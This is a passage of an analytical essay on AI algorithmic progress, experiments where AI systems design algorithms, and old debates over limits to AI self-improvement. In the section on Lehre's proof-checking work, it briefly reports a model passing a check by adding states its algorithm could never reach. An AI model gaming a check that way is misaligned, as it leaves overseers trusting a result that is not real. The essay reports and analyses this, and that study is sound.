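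Because k appears in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20 times. A smaller k attributes less of past progress to computation and more to software, and it also makes each unit of software progress equivalent to more computation. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

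The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to match an existing capability. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured this in 2025 by drawing lines through models with similar scores and different release dates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives his median estimate as 16 times a year and his overall guess as 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites his work among its sources for a range that goes up to 60.

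Such trend lines are often drawn through only a few points. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, a model with similar performance, and used about a fifth of the computation. Extending a line through these two points for a year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

Catching up can also be much easier than advancing the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied, while the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000 times. One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, and a developer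 with no better model to copy can't save computation this way.

The newest measurement comes from an experiment in which Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models from scratch using published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that training efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
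|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catch-up progress | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's guess, with post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

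The narrow range in the last row covers only statistical error in one small experiment. None of the estimates fully measures progress in post-training, because developers publish little about how much computation they use for it. Epoch AI reports that the first models trained to reason at length before answering had an advantage on some science and mathematics tests equivalent to about ten times more training computation, though they cost more to run.

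All these estimates show improvement, and most suggest that computation requirements fall several-fold each year. This counts against the simplest version of the 2011 argument, because training is a central procedure in AI and its software was clearly not near a limit. But the estimates don't establish where the gains came from, or whether they would continue without more hardware.

### Better algorithms or better data

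Epoch AI points out that if training efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

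Patel and Han's experiment supports this at small scale. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, switching from the oldest text collection to the newest improved models as much as using 12 times the computation would, and switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest was equivalent to 3.7 times. Early collections contained web pages with fairly simple filtering, while recent ones use classifiers trained to choose the pages that improve a model most. The two gains overlap. Making both changes was equivalent to only about 15 times the computation, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the gains would give.

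These results may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to waste, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Their tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on a collection called the Pile did worse than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because the Pile contains code, patents and scientific papers, which don't help with such questions.

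If progress comes mainly from data, limits on algorithms have little bearing on it. However, most of the datasets tested were selected from the same web archive, and filtering a fixed archive cannot keep producing gains indefinitely. Further progress would need new data, which AI systems might generate themselves.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small transformers and undid one modern improvement at a time, including changes to the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), the schedule for changing its step size, the formulas applied between layers, the rescaling that keeps training stable, and the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

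They also compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. At the smallest scale, all the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

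Most of the missing gain appears only when models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the part of the loss above 1.9 fell with computation C as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Halving that part of the loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much computation with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows as computation increases. In contrast, a transformer without the later improvements had almost the same exponent as a modern one.

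The other change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide computation between model size and data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues led them to spend most of their extra computation on larger models. The Chinchilla paper later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little computation on moderately sized models but more and more on very large ones.

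When the results are extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets of about 10²² operations, switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, and the new balance for a 3.7-fold gain. All the changes combined give a 3,360-fold gain, and these two account for 88% of the doublings in it.

The extrapolation is fragile. The largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and training budgets in 2023 were more than 10,000 times larger than the experiments' budgets. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% could lower the total to 485 or raise it to about 36,000, even with the small-scale results held fixed. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have studied at large scale.

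The total also depends on which model's performance has to be matched. According to the fitted curves, a modern transformer could use a few hundred times less computation to match an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget, but an LSTM would need a few thousand times more to match a transformer trained on that budget.

The choice of starting point can even create apparent progress where there is none. Suppose developers train the same improved transformer with more computation each year. Its advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero.

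### What this means with fixed hardware

Past rates of progress may therefore overstate the progress an AI could make with only the hardware it already has. Some of the measured gain came from developers applying the same few ideas at larger scales, and that part would stop if computation stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

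*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the available training computation caps how good a model can get, however good its algorithms are. Automated researchers could then invent better algorithms that would bring no improvement until someone built more computers. Such algorithms would also be hard to find, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

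But the fixed hardware could be large. If every developer in 2023 had still been using LSTMs, switching to transformers would have made training hundreds of times more efficient on the computers they already owned. Because that gain depends on scale, the same invention cannot provide it again, but another architecture might offer a similar gain at today's computing budgets. Such changes have been rare, so there is little reason to expect one whenever it is needed.

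There is also some evidence of progress without much more computation. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year even though training budgets grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### How much room is left

The main attempts to estimate how much more efficient training could become start from the human brain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person would then use about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds. They also assume that the first AI able to take over AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train, and that once trained it will be as useful per operation as a human expert. Training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty,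 they estimate the gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. The table shows their assumptions and how much each one affects the total.

| Assumption | Value | Effect on the headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain | 10¹⁵ operations per second | A brain 100 times faster removes two powers of ten |
| Training run for the AI | 10²⁸ operations | A run of 10²⁶ removes two, and one of 10²⁹ adds one |
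| The brain sees too little data for its size | 10–100,000 times | Dropping this removes one to five |
| Human learning material could be more relevant and better presented | 9–3,000 times | Dropping this removes about one to three and a half |
| Learning algorithms and teamwork could be better than those of humans | about 80–300,000 times | Dropping this removes about two to five and a half |

Multiplying the gains in the last three rows gives between 4 and 14 powers of ten. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 powers of ten.

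Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates a possible gain of about 12 powers of ten, but this is not independent support. It adds five to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of four to ten because it assumes a training run of 10²⁹ operations. Both calculations find more room for improvement when the training run is less efficient, so their results depend partly on a forecast of how inefficient future training will be.

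The most doubtful assumption is that the brain sees too little data. Davidson and Houlden count 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and one data point per second, or 10⁹ in all. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a network that size would need two million times as much data. In the Chinchilla formula, more than 99% of the avoidable loss would then come from the shortage of data, and a smaller network with more data could reach the same loss with about 30,000 times less computation. A mind as capable as a person's would then take roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, three times as many as Patel and Han used for the largest of their small models. A formula fitted to transformers trained on text is very weak evidence for this, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

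The comparison with human learning is better supported, because people learn with whatever computation their brains perform. But a baby's brain already has some structure, and the calculation leaves out the computation evolution needed to produce it. The human genome holds only about 10⁹ bits, so a description of that structure could fit in a file of about 125 megabytes. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find an equally good starting point for an AI.

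Davidson and Houlden describe their estimates as partly guesswork. They also note that Epoch AI's historical data contain no efficiency gain much larger than the hundredfold gain over three years for models at GPT-2's level, so even their lowest estimate would far exceed past gains.

Finally, they mean that better software could make a model trained with a fixed amount of computation much more capable, not that it could cut the computation needed to train the same model by the same factor. Cutting 10²⁸ operations by sixteen powers of ten would leave 10¹², which a good laptop can perform in about a second. They think no algorithm could train an expert-level AI with that little computation, so the limit on reducing the computation for a given model could be much closer.

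## Tests of whether AI systems can find better algorithms when asked

An AI can benefit from room for improvement only if it can find the better algorithms. People have found such algorithms at unpredictable times. AI systems may do better, and since 2023 researchers have been testing this by giving them problems and checking what they produce.

A test can show that an AI improves algorithms on demand only if the testers choose the problem before the search starts, know in advance roughly how much the search will cost and how long it will take, and count the failures. Many published successes do not meet these conditions. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems at $200 each and solves 50. Its owner could publish only those 50 and truthfully say that each solution took $200 of computation. But with the failures included, each solution cost $4,000, and someone who needed one particular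 problem solved had only a 5% chance of success.

When an AI fails to find a better algorithm, trying again may not help, because the known one may already be the best possible. The AI usually can't tell whether it was unlucky or no better algorithm exists.

### Propose, score and repeat

In 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which searches for programs by trial and error. A language model writes a program, and an automatic scorer runs it on test problems and scores the results. FunSearch stores the highest-scoring programs and prompts the model with a few of them to write a better one. It can repeat this loop millions of times.

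One of FunSearch's tasks was to pack items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has space for it. FunSearch let the language model rewrite only the short function that ranks the bins. On tests with 5,000 items, the standard rule used about 4% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used about 0.7% more. The new rule chooses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing can fill.

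FunSearch was less reliable at finding large sets of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs found the new record of 512 points.

Later systems give the language model more information than a score. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2026) describes one for problems such as scheduling airline crews. A second AI component writes small programs that measure how good solutions differ from bad ones, and the language model uses the results to decide what to change. The system also keeps programs that do well on different instances, because the language model may be able to combine their strategies. Yu and colleagues score programs on half of their instances and test them on the other half, because a program can score well by exploiting quirks of the instances it was developed on.

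The loop needs a fast way to score programs. Scoring a million programs at one second each takes 12 days on one processor, or less than two hours on 150. But if the programs are new ways to train a large AI model and each test takes a month, one set of computers can score only 12 a year. Tests on small models are faster but can miss gains that appear only at large scale.

Timing a program on test inputs shows whether it is faster on those inputs, but can't establish its worst-case running time for every input size. A loop that scores programs this way is therefore better suited to finding practical speedups than to lowering an asymptotic bound.

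### Sorting routines and Google's computers

AlphaDev, which DeepMind also published in 2023, builds a program one machine instruction at a time and learns from rewards for correct and fast programs. It doesn't use a language model. DeepMind applied it to the routines that a widely used C++ library runs to sort up to five items. For three items, AlphaDev found a routine with 17 instructions instead of 18, and for five items, one with 42 instead of 46.

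The library's maintainers adopted the new routines, which made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. These speedups don't conflict with the n log n limit, which counts only comparisons.

AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies FunSearch's loop to whole programs instead of one short function. Besides its work on matrix multiplication, DeepMind reported these gains:

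| Target | Gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's AI model | 23% faster |
| Gemini's training as a whole | 1% less time |
| An attention routine for GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |

The second and third rows show that a faster routine can have little effect on total training time. A 23% increase in speed reduces a routine's running time by about 19%. If this reduced total training time by 1%, the routine accounted for only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast replacement would have saved only about 5%.

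These were useful targets that people had chosen in advance. DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it for 20%. But DeepMind gave no such count for the engineering tasks, so the table doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve failed to speed up a routine at Google.

### Anthropic's training-code task

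Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with its May 2025 model to about 52 times with its April 2026 model. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

This test is close to what "on demand" requires, because the target is the same every time and a computer can measure the result quickly. The 52-fold speed-up is mostly a constant-factor gain from better code. The program still has to do the same training job, so training efficiency has not improved 52-fold.

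The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's program leaves a lot of room for improvement, as did the Python program for multiplying matrices that experts made more than 60,000 times faster. AlphaEvolve saved 1% on Gemini's training code, which Google's engineers had already tuned. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that the models became much better at finding inefficiencies that were already in the program. Once a model has removed them, it can't get the same speedup again.

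### Rules for solvers

Integer programming solvers are another target that is easy to score. When several quantities in a solution are fractional, a solver must choose which one to branch on. A careful choice reduces the number of branches but takes time to make.

In *LLM4Branch*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short formulas for this choice, each using up to ten of 91 measurements that describe a candidate quantity. Their system tested each formula on a few instances and discarded it if the results were poor. Otherwise, a separate program tuned the numbers in the formula by running the solver repeatedly, and the system gave the final solving times to the language model before it wrote the next formula. In one example, this process ran for 200 rounds, starting from a rule that chose at random.

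The table shows average solving times for set cover problems, compared with a standard rule designed by people.

| Instances | Standard rule | AI-written rule | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.67 seconds | 3.21 seconds | 1.77 |
| Medium | 53.8 seconds | 37.6 seconds | 1.43 |
| Hard | 983 seconds | 953 seconds | 1.03 |

On the easy instances, the AI-written rule needed 166 branches on average and the standard rule 55, but the AI-written rule was still faster because it spent much less time on each choice. This advantage almost disappeared on the hard instances, where the solver finished 61 runs with the AI-written rule and 60 with the standard one. A neural network running on a GPU was faster than both on medium and hard instances. The AI-written rules are specialised, so they are most useful to someone who has to solve many similar problems.

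In 2025 Cunxi Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA had AI agents rewrite whole satisfiability solvers. The agents started with solvers from the 2024 competition and used its instances to score their rewrites. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's instances, which hadn't been used for scoring. This is strong evidence that AI can improve mature software. But the original solvers already contained clause learning and decades of other ideas, so the result doesn't show that the agents could have invented those ideas.

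### A single request

Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested how well a language model designs algorithms without a long search. The problems came from operations research (OR), the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to order. Baek wrote one prompt describing each of ten problem classes and did not adjust the wording to get better results. The model could run programs, within a fixed limit, and had to return one algorithm for the whole class. Baek then ran that algorithm on instances that were not in the prompt, allowing 30 seconds for each.

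The strongest model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The table compares its algorithms' results with the best result for each instance in the papers that supplied them.

| Problem | Instances | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock, fixed delivery times | 19 | 1.27% |
| Ordering stock, random delivery times | 7 | 0.60% |
| Ordering from two suppliers | 6 | −0.03% |
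| Supplying several locations from a warehouse | 2 | 11.21% |
| Small queueing networks (two classes) | 7 | 0.00% |
| Production lines that items pass through repeatedly | 6 | 5.00% |
| Choosing which products to offer (three classes) | 3,393 | 0.00% |

Many of the zeros are good results. For both kinds of small queueing network, for example, the best earlier method was exact, so nobody could improve on it. The model matched it with a general algorithm it wrote in response to one request. The largest improvement is much less informative, because it comes from only two instances.

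The algorithms adapt existing ideas. The best one for ordering stock with fixed delivery times takes a known policy and adds a term for how much demand varies. Baek found no major new principle in the two cases examined closely, and notes that some of the improvement may come from good published ideas the earlier papers had not tested. The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Baek partly checked for this by trying the algorithms on new instances.

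The test meets the conditions for "on demand" unusually well. Baek chose the problems in advance, fixed the budget and published the complete record of every run, including a failure. When Baek asked for one algorithm to cover every type of queueing network, the result was much worse than the algorithms for the separate types. The four models came out within eight months of each other, and the later ones did much better. But all ten problems had an established literature, so the results don't show how well a model would do on a problem without one.

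### Algorithms that come with a proof

Baek's algorithms have no guarantee on inputs unlike the ones tested. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, asks AI models for both an algorithm and a Lean proof of its running time. These algorithms optimise a hidden function by querying it, and their running time is the expected number of queries.

The model first proposes an algorithm, and Lean checks basic properties, such as whether the algorithm uses the answers to its queries. The model then defines a potential, a number that measures how far the algorithm is from finding the optimum. If the potential starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.01 per query on average, the algorithm needs at most 100 queries on average. Most of the work is finding a suitable potential and proving how fast it falls.

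Lehre designed one problem to reduce the chance that the models had seen it before. The points in a network form a hidden cycle, and the task is to select as many points as possible without selecting two neighbours. A standard evolutionary algorithm, which makes small random changes and keeps the improvements, takes exponential time. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, produced an algorithm that relies on the fact that a query containing only two points reveals whether they are neighbours. The algorithm colours one point, guesses until it finds a neighbour, gives the neighbour the opposite colour, and continues from there. Each step takes about n guesses, so it colours the whole cycle in about n² queries and then selects all the points of one colour.

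In the main experiments, 12 of 15 runs ended with a complete proof. One of these proved only an exponential bound. In two others, the algorithm does much of its work between queries, which this measure of running time doesn't count. One of these algorithms, for example, finds out which points are linked and then solves an NP-hard problem exactly without adding to its measured running time. The other nine runs proved a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on uncounted computation.

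The baseline in these runs was random guessing, which takes about 2ⁿ queries and is much easier to beat than the best known algorithm. On one textbook problem, finding a hidden string of n bits from the number of positions where each guess differs from it, the model proved a bound of order n³ for a method that actually takes about n log n queries, and the best known method is faster still. Lehre also reports the unsuccessful runs. When asked to do everything at once for the cycle problem, Fable 5.1 returned random guessing. In an early version of the system, a model passed one of the checks by adding states that its algorithm could never reach, so a scorer has to be hard to fool as well as needing little computation.

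### Reinventing known algorithms

None of these tests shows whether a language model could have come up with a basic algorithm it had never read about. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by making three small open models forget a chosen algorithm. They trained the models to stop revealing anything about it, then gave them programming problems that call for it. The models could run code and get feedback on failed attempts.

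Zhao and colleagues did this for 20 algorithms, giving each model 128 attempts at each level of help. For nine of the algorithms, all three models failed on every attempt without hints. The table shows how often the most successful model, Gemma-4-12B, recovered four algorithms discussed earlier.

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane's maximum subarray method | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
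| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Euclid's greatest common divisor | 37.5% | 40.6% | 67.2% |
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |

The model could usually carry out Strassen's method when given the steps, so when it failed without them, it probably hadn't found the idea. Feedback on failed attempts kept the models from stopping early and raised their success rates, but in a separate comparison it didn't help them recover any additional algorithms.

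The experiment may overstate the models' inventiveness. The models had not completely forgotten the algorithms, so they may have recalled some solutions rather than reinvented them. The task descriptions also asked for a particular running time, such as n² for shortest paths, which revealed that an algorithm that fast exists. An AI looking for an unknown algorithm would not know whether there is one to find.

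Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the success rates as a rough upper limit on what current systems can invent, since their three models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters. Much stronger systems have produced algorithms that were in no textbook, including the 3SUM algorithm that Claude discovered and the new matrix multiplication methods from OpenAI's model. Aaronson also reports that four researchers improved the best method for estimating many properties of an unknown quantum state from a few copies, and that they credited the main ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

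### How often the attempts succeed

A list of discoveries can show that AI systems are able to find new algorithms, but not how often they succeed. The best evidence on their success rate comes from trials on difficult mathematical problems, most of which require proofs rather than algorithms. The table compares four trials of OpenAI models in 2026.

| Trial | Who chose the problems | Attempted | Solved |
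|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | Outside mathematicians | 10 | 5 |
| OpenAI's August release | OpenAI | Not disclosed | 10 |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Epoch AI | 68 | 2 |

First Proof was a challenge with problems that its authors had already solved, so every problem had a solution. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at all ten. The score in the table comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, which adds that experts reviewed the model's answers and asked it to expand some of them. The model therefore had some human help, but OpenAI could not leave out the problems the model failed to solve.

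The August release is much weaker evidence about rates. Its ten results include constructions, disproofs of conjectures and the lower bounds on the permanent and the closest vector problem, but no new algorithms. OpenAI calls them "a selection" and says the tokens needed to find all ten cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) interprets this as $2,000 per problem, but notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many failed attempts it had paid for.

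Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each one. The average cost of a success depends heavily on the total number of problems tried, which is missing. If every attempt cost $200, each success cost $400 if OpenAI tried 20 problems, or $20,000 if it tried 1,000.

The choice of problems may have mattered as much as the new model. Mowshowitz reports that, within a day of the release, the mathematician Levent Alpoge solved five of the ten with the existing model Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Those five were apparently already within reach, but nobody knew which open problems to try. An AI that needs a particular algorithm can't switch to easier problems.

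OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it published 722 manuscripts from a later, unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure. The manuscripts are in 372 groups, and a group can contain several proofs or consequences of one result. If each group answers a different problem, OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of the 4,000 problems.

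On average, each published result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. If the failed attempts took equally long, the total was about 32 hours per published group, which is still very little for an open research problem.

The success rate could be higher or lower than 9%. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved more. But some of the published proofs may be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 on the day after the release.

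OpenAI did not publish its prompts either, though Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group had urged AI companies to do so. Without the prompts, outsiders can't repeat the trial or tell how much guidance the model had.

Some of the October results are new algorithms, including ones for multiplying matrices and long integers that are so far impractical. Others concern the limits of algorithms, such as a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would mean that several simple approximation algorithms are the best possible unless P = NP. The 9% rate therefore covers many kinds of open mathematical problems, and the rate for finding faster algorithms could be very different.

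The Erdős set consists of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with both the problems and the budget fixed in advance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68, or about 3%. With so few successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, so chance alone could explain the difference from OpenAI's 9%.

The test is also stricter, because the answers have to be in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than the mathematics itself. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a known theorem that nobody had translated into Lean.

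Some failures may be weak evidence about the AI's ability, because some problems have no solution of the required kind. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of a different set of open problems are unsolvable in the form it asks for. Similarly, many of the families in Liu's survey already match a lower bound, so an AI that tried to improve the growth rate of every family would fail on those however capable it was.

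A system that solves only 3% of the problems it attempts will still make many discoveries if it attempts thousands, and its owner can predict roughly how many. Predicting which problems it will solve is much harder. So an AI could use whatever improvements it found this way, but it couldn't count on finding a better algorithm for the procedure that was slowing it down. It could be much more confident of some improvement to a program that runs slowly and is easy to time, as in Anthropic's task.

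## What a limit on algorithms would mean for AI self-improvement

According to the 2011 argument, if basic algorithms are close to their limits, an AI can improve itself only so much by rewriting its software. Some basic algorithms probably are close to their limits. But an AI could still improve a great deal if most of its work doesn't depend on them, or if it can get equally good results without running them.

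### The replies of 2011

The commenter's opponents on LessWrong mostly accepted that some procedures can't get much faster, but one of them argued that these were the wrong procedures to look at. In 2011 people had a huge range of skills that no program had, and nobody had shown that the known methods for them were close to optimal. An AI could gain a lot by getting better at those skills, even if it sorted lists no faster. The same participant also pointed out that humans were the first species on Earth able to build a civilisation, which suggests there is room for abilities above ours.

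The commenter agreed that human thinking is far from optimal in places, but doubted that improving on it would help an AI improve itself. For example, an AI that recognised faces with far less computation would be no better at rewriting its own code. That is true of face recognition, but AI research depends on other human skills, such as coming up with ideas, judging which ones deserve an experiment and working out why an experiment failed. These skills matter directly for self-improvement, so the commenter's answer doesn't meet the objection.

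Another participant argued that the central problem of machine intelligence is inductive inference (using past observations to predict new ones) and that known methods for it were nowhere near the best possible. The commenter replied that good predictions may take too long to compute. An AI with a complete theory of physics would still have to work out how a particular protein folds, and most models of protein folding are NP-hard.

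Later events supported the participant's view. Training a language model is a form of inductive inference, and by most estimates it has become several times more efficient each year. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics. AlphaFold 2 doesn't solve every instance of the NP-hard problem, but biologists don't need a method that does.

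People in the thread also disagreed about speed. The field of AI was then about half a million hours old, and one participant noted that computer components can work about a million times faster than people. An AI with human-like research skills and plenty of hardware might therefore repeat the field's whole history in hours or weeks. The commenter answered that all this thinking might still produce only very small gains. The participant's estimate also assumes that progress had depended mainly on how fast people could think rather than on how long they had to wait for experiments.

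### Naam's N² argument

In 2014 the science fiction author Ramez Naam argued that designing a mind gets disproportionately harder as the mind gets more intelligent. He compared this to computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a problem of size N. If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design.

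Naam applied this to an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. In the updated version of his post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he says that this AI's successor would be 40% more intelligent than the AI and the next one 19% more intelligent again, with the gains "topping out at an overall doubling". In the original version, which Gwern quotes, he calculated that the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That can't be right, since the AI could copy itself. Naam had divided by √2 when he should have multiplied.

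Suppose the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, so the AI does twice as much design work in the same time. On an N² problem, twice the work gives a result √2 times as good, so the AI's successor has an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.83. That successor is 1.41 times as intelligent as its designer, so the next AI improves on it by a factor of √1.41, or about 1.19. Each factor is the square root of the one before, and all the factors together multiply to 2, so the AIs never exceed an intelligence of 2 × 2, or 4.

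This ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that each AI has the same amount of time and starts its design from nothing. If each AI instead builds on the design it inherits, going from 2 to 3 takes 9 − 4 = 5 units of work rather than 9. With the same numbers, the next three generations then reach about 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and later ones keep gaining almost 2 points each. Gwern similarly objects to the fixed budget, because an AI that needs more computation for the next step might be able to get it.

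Naam's main conclusion still holds after the correction. In a takeoff, each improvement comes faster than the last, but here the gains stay steady at 2 points per generation. Paul Baumbart, one of Naam's readers, plotted several levels of difficulty, and Naam concluded that a takeoff happens only if the difficulty of creating intelligence is linear or very close to it.

But nobody knows whether the difficulty grows as N² or at some other rate, and "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

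Naam also gives the real example of Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop has helped to drive rapid progress, but the time taken for chip speed to double has stayed roughly constant. However, people remain part of the loop, and Intel's engineers don't think twice as fast when its chips double in speed. The example may therefore be a poor guide to an AI that does all the work itself.

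### Gwern's objections, premise by premise

Partly in response to Naam, Gwern reconstructs the broader argument that hard problems will keep even a very intelligent AI from having much effect.

The argument assumes that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult. NP-hardness concerns exact answers on the worst inputs, and Gwern also replies that people can often change the task. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if someone puts barcodes on the floor. America's National Security Agency has read encrypted data by bugging computers and stealing keys, without solving the mathematical problems that protect the data. This objection succeeds for most practical tasks. It is weakest where someone deliberately chooses hard instances, as cipher designers do, but little AI research is like that.

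The next premise is that an agent can solve such tasks only when they are small. Gwern cites a 2012 planning program that turned a problem about satellites into a formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. A solver solved the formula in 14.5 seconds. The same kind of solver can fail on much smaller formulas, so the premise is true for some instances but badly wrong for others.

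The argument's conclusion is that even the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Gwern answers that better code and special hardware can make one agent orders of magnitude faster than another, which lets it handle inputs several times as large. This is right for polynomial algorithms. An agent that is 1,000 times faster can handle inputs about 32 times as large if the running time is n², and 10 times as large if it is n³. But if the running time is 2ⁿ, the same advantage adds only 10 to n, and being a million times faster adds only 20. Gwern's objection therefore fails for exponential running times unless the agent also has a better method.

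The argument then assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards. Gwern points out that a small advantage can decide almost everything in a competition. A chess program with a 94% chance of winning each game would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. How large a gain looks also depends on the scale. A forum post titled *Summary* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI could become vastly more intelligent by improving itself, cites evidence of exponential growth in hardware producing only linear gains in performance. But in chess, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds.

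This objection shows that the premise doesn't hold as a general rule, but it does little to weaken the 2011 argument. An AI isn't competing with anyone while it speeds up its own code, and a program that runs 1% faster saves only about 1% of its running time.

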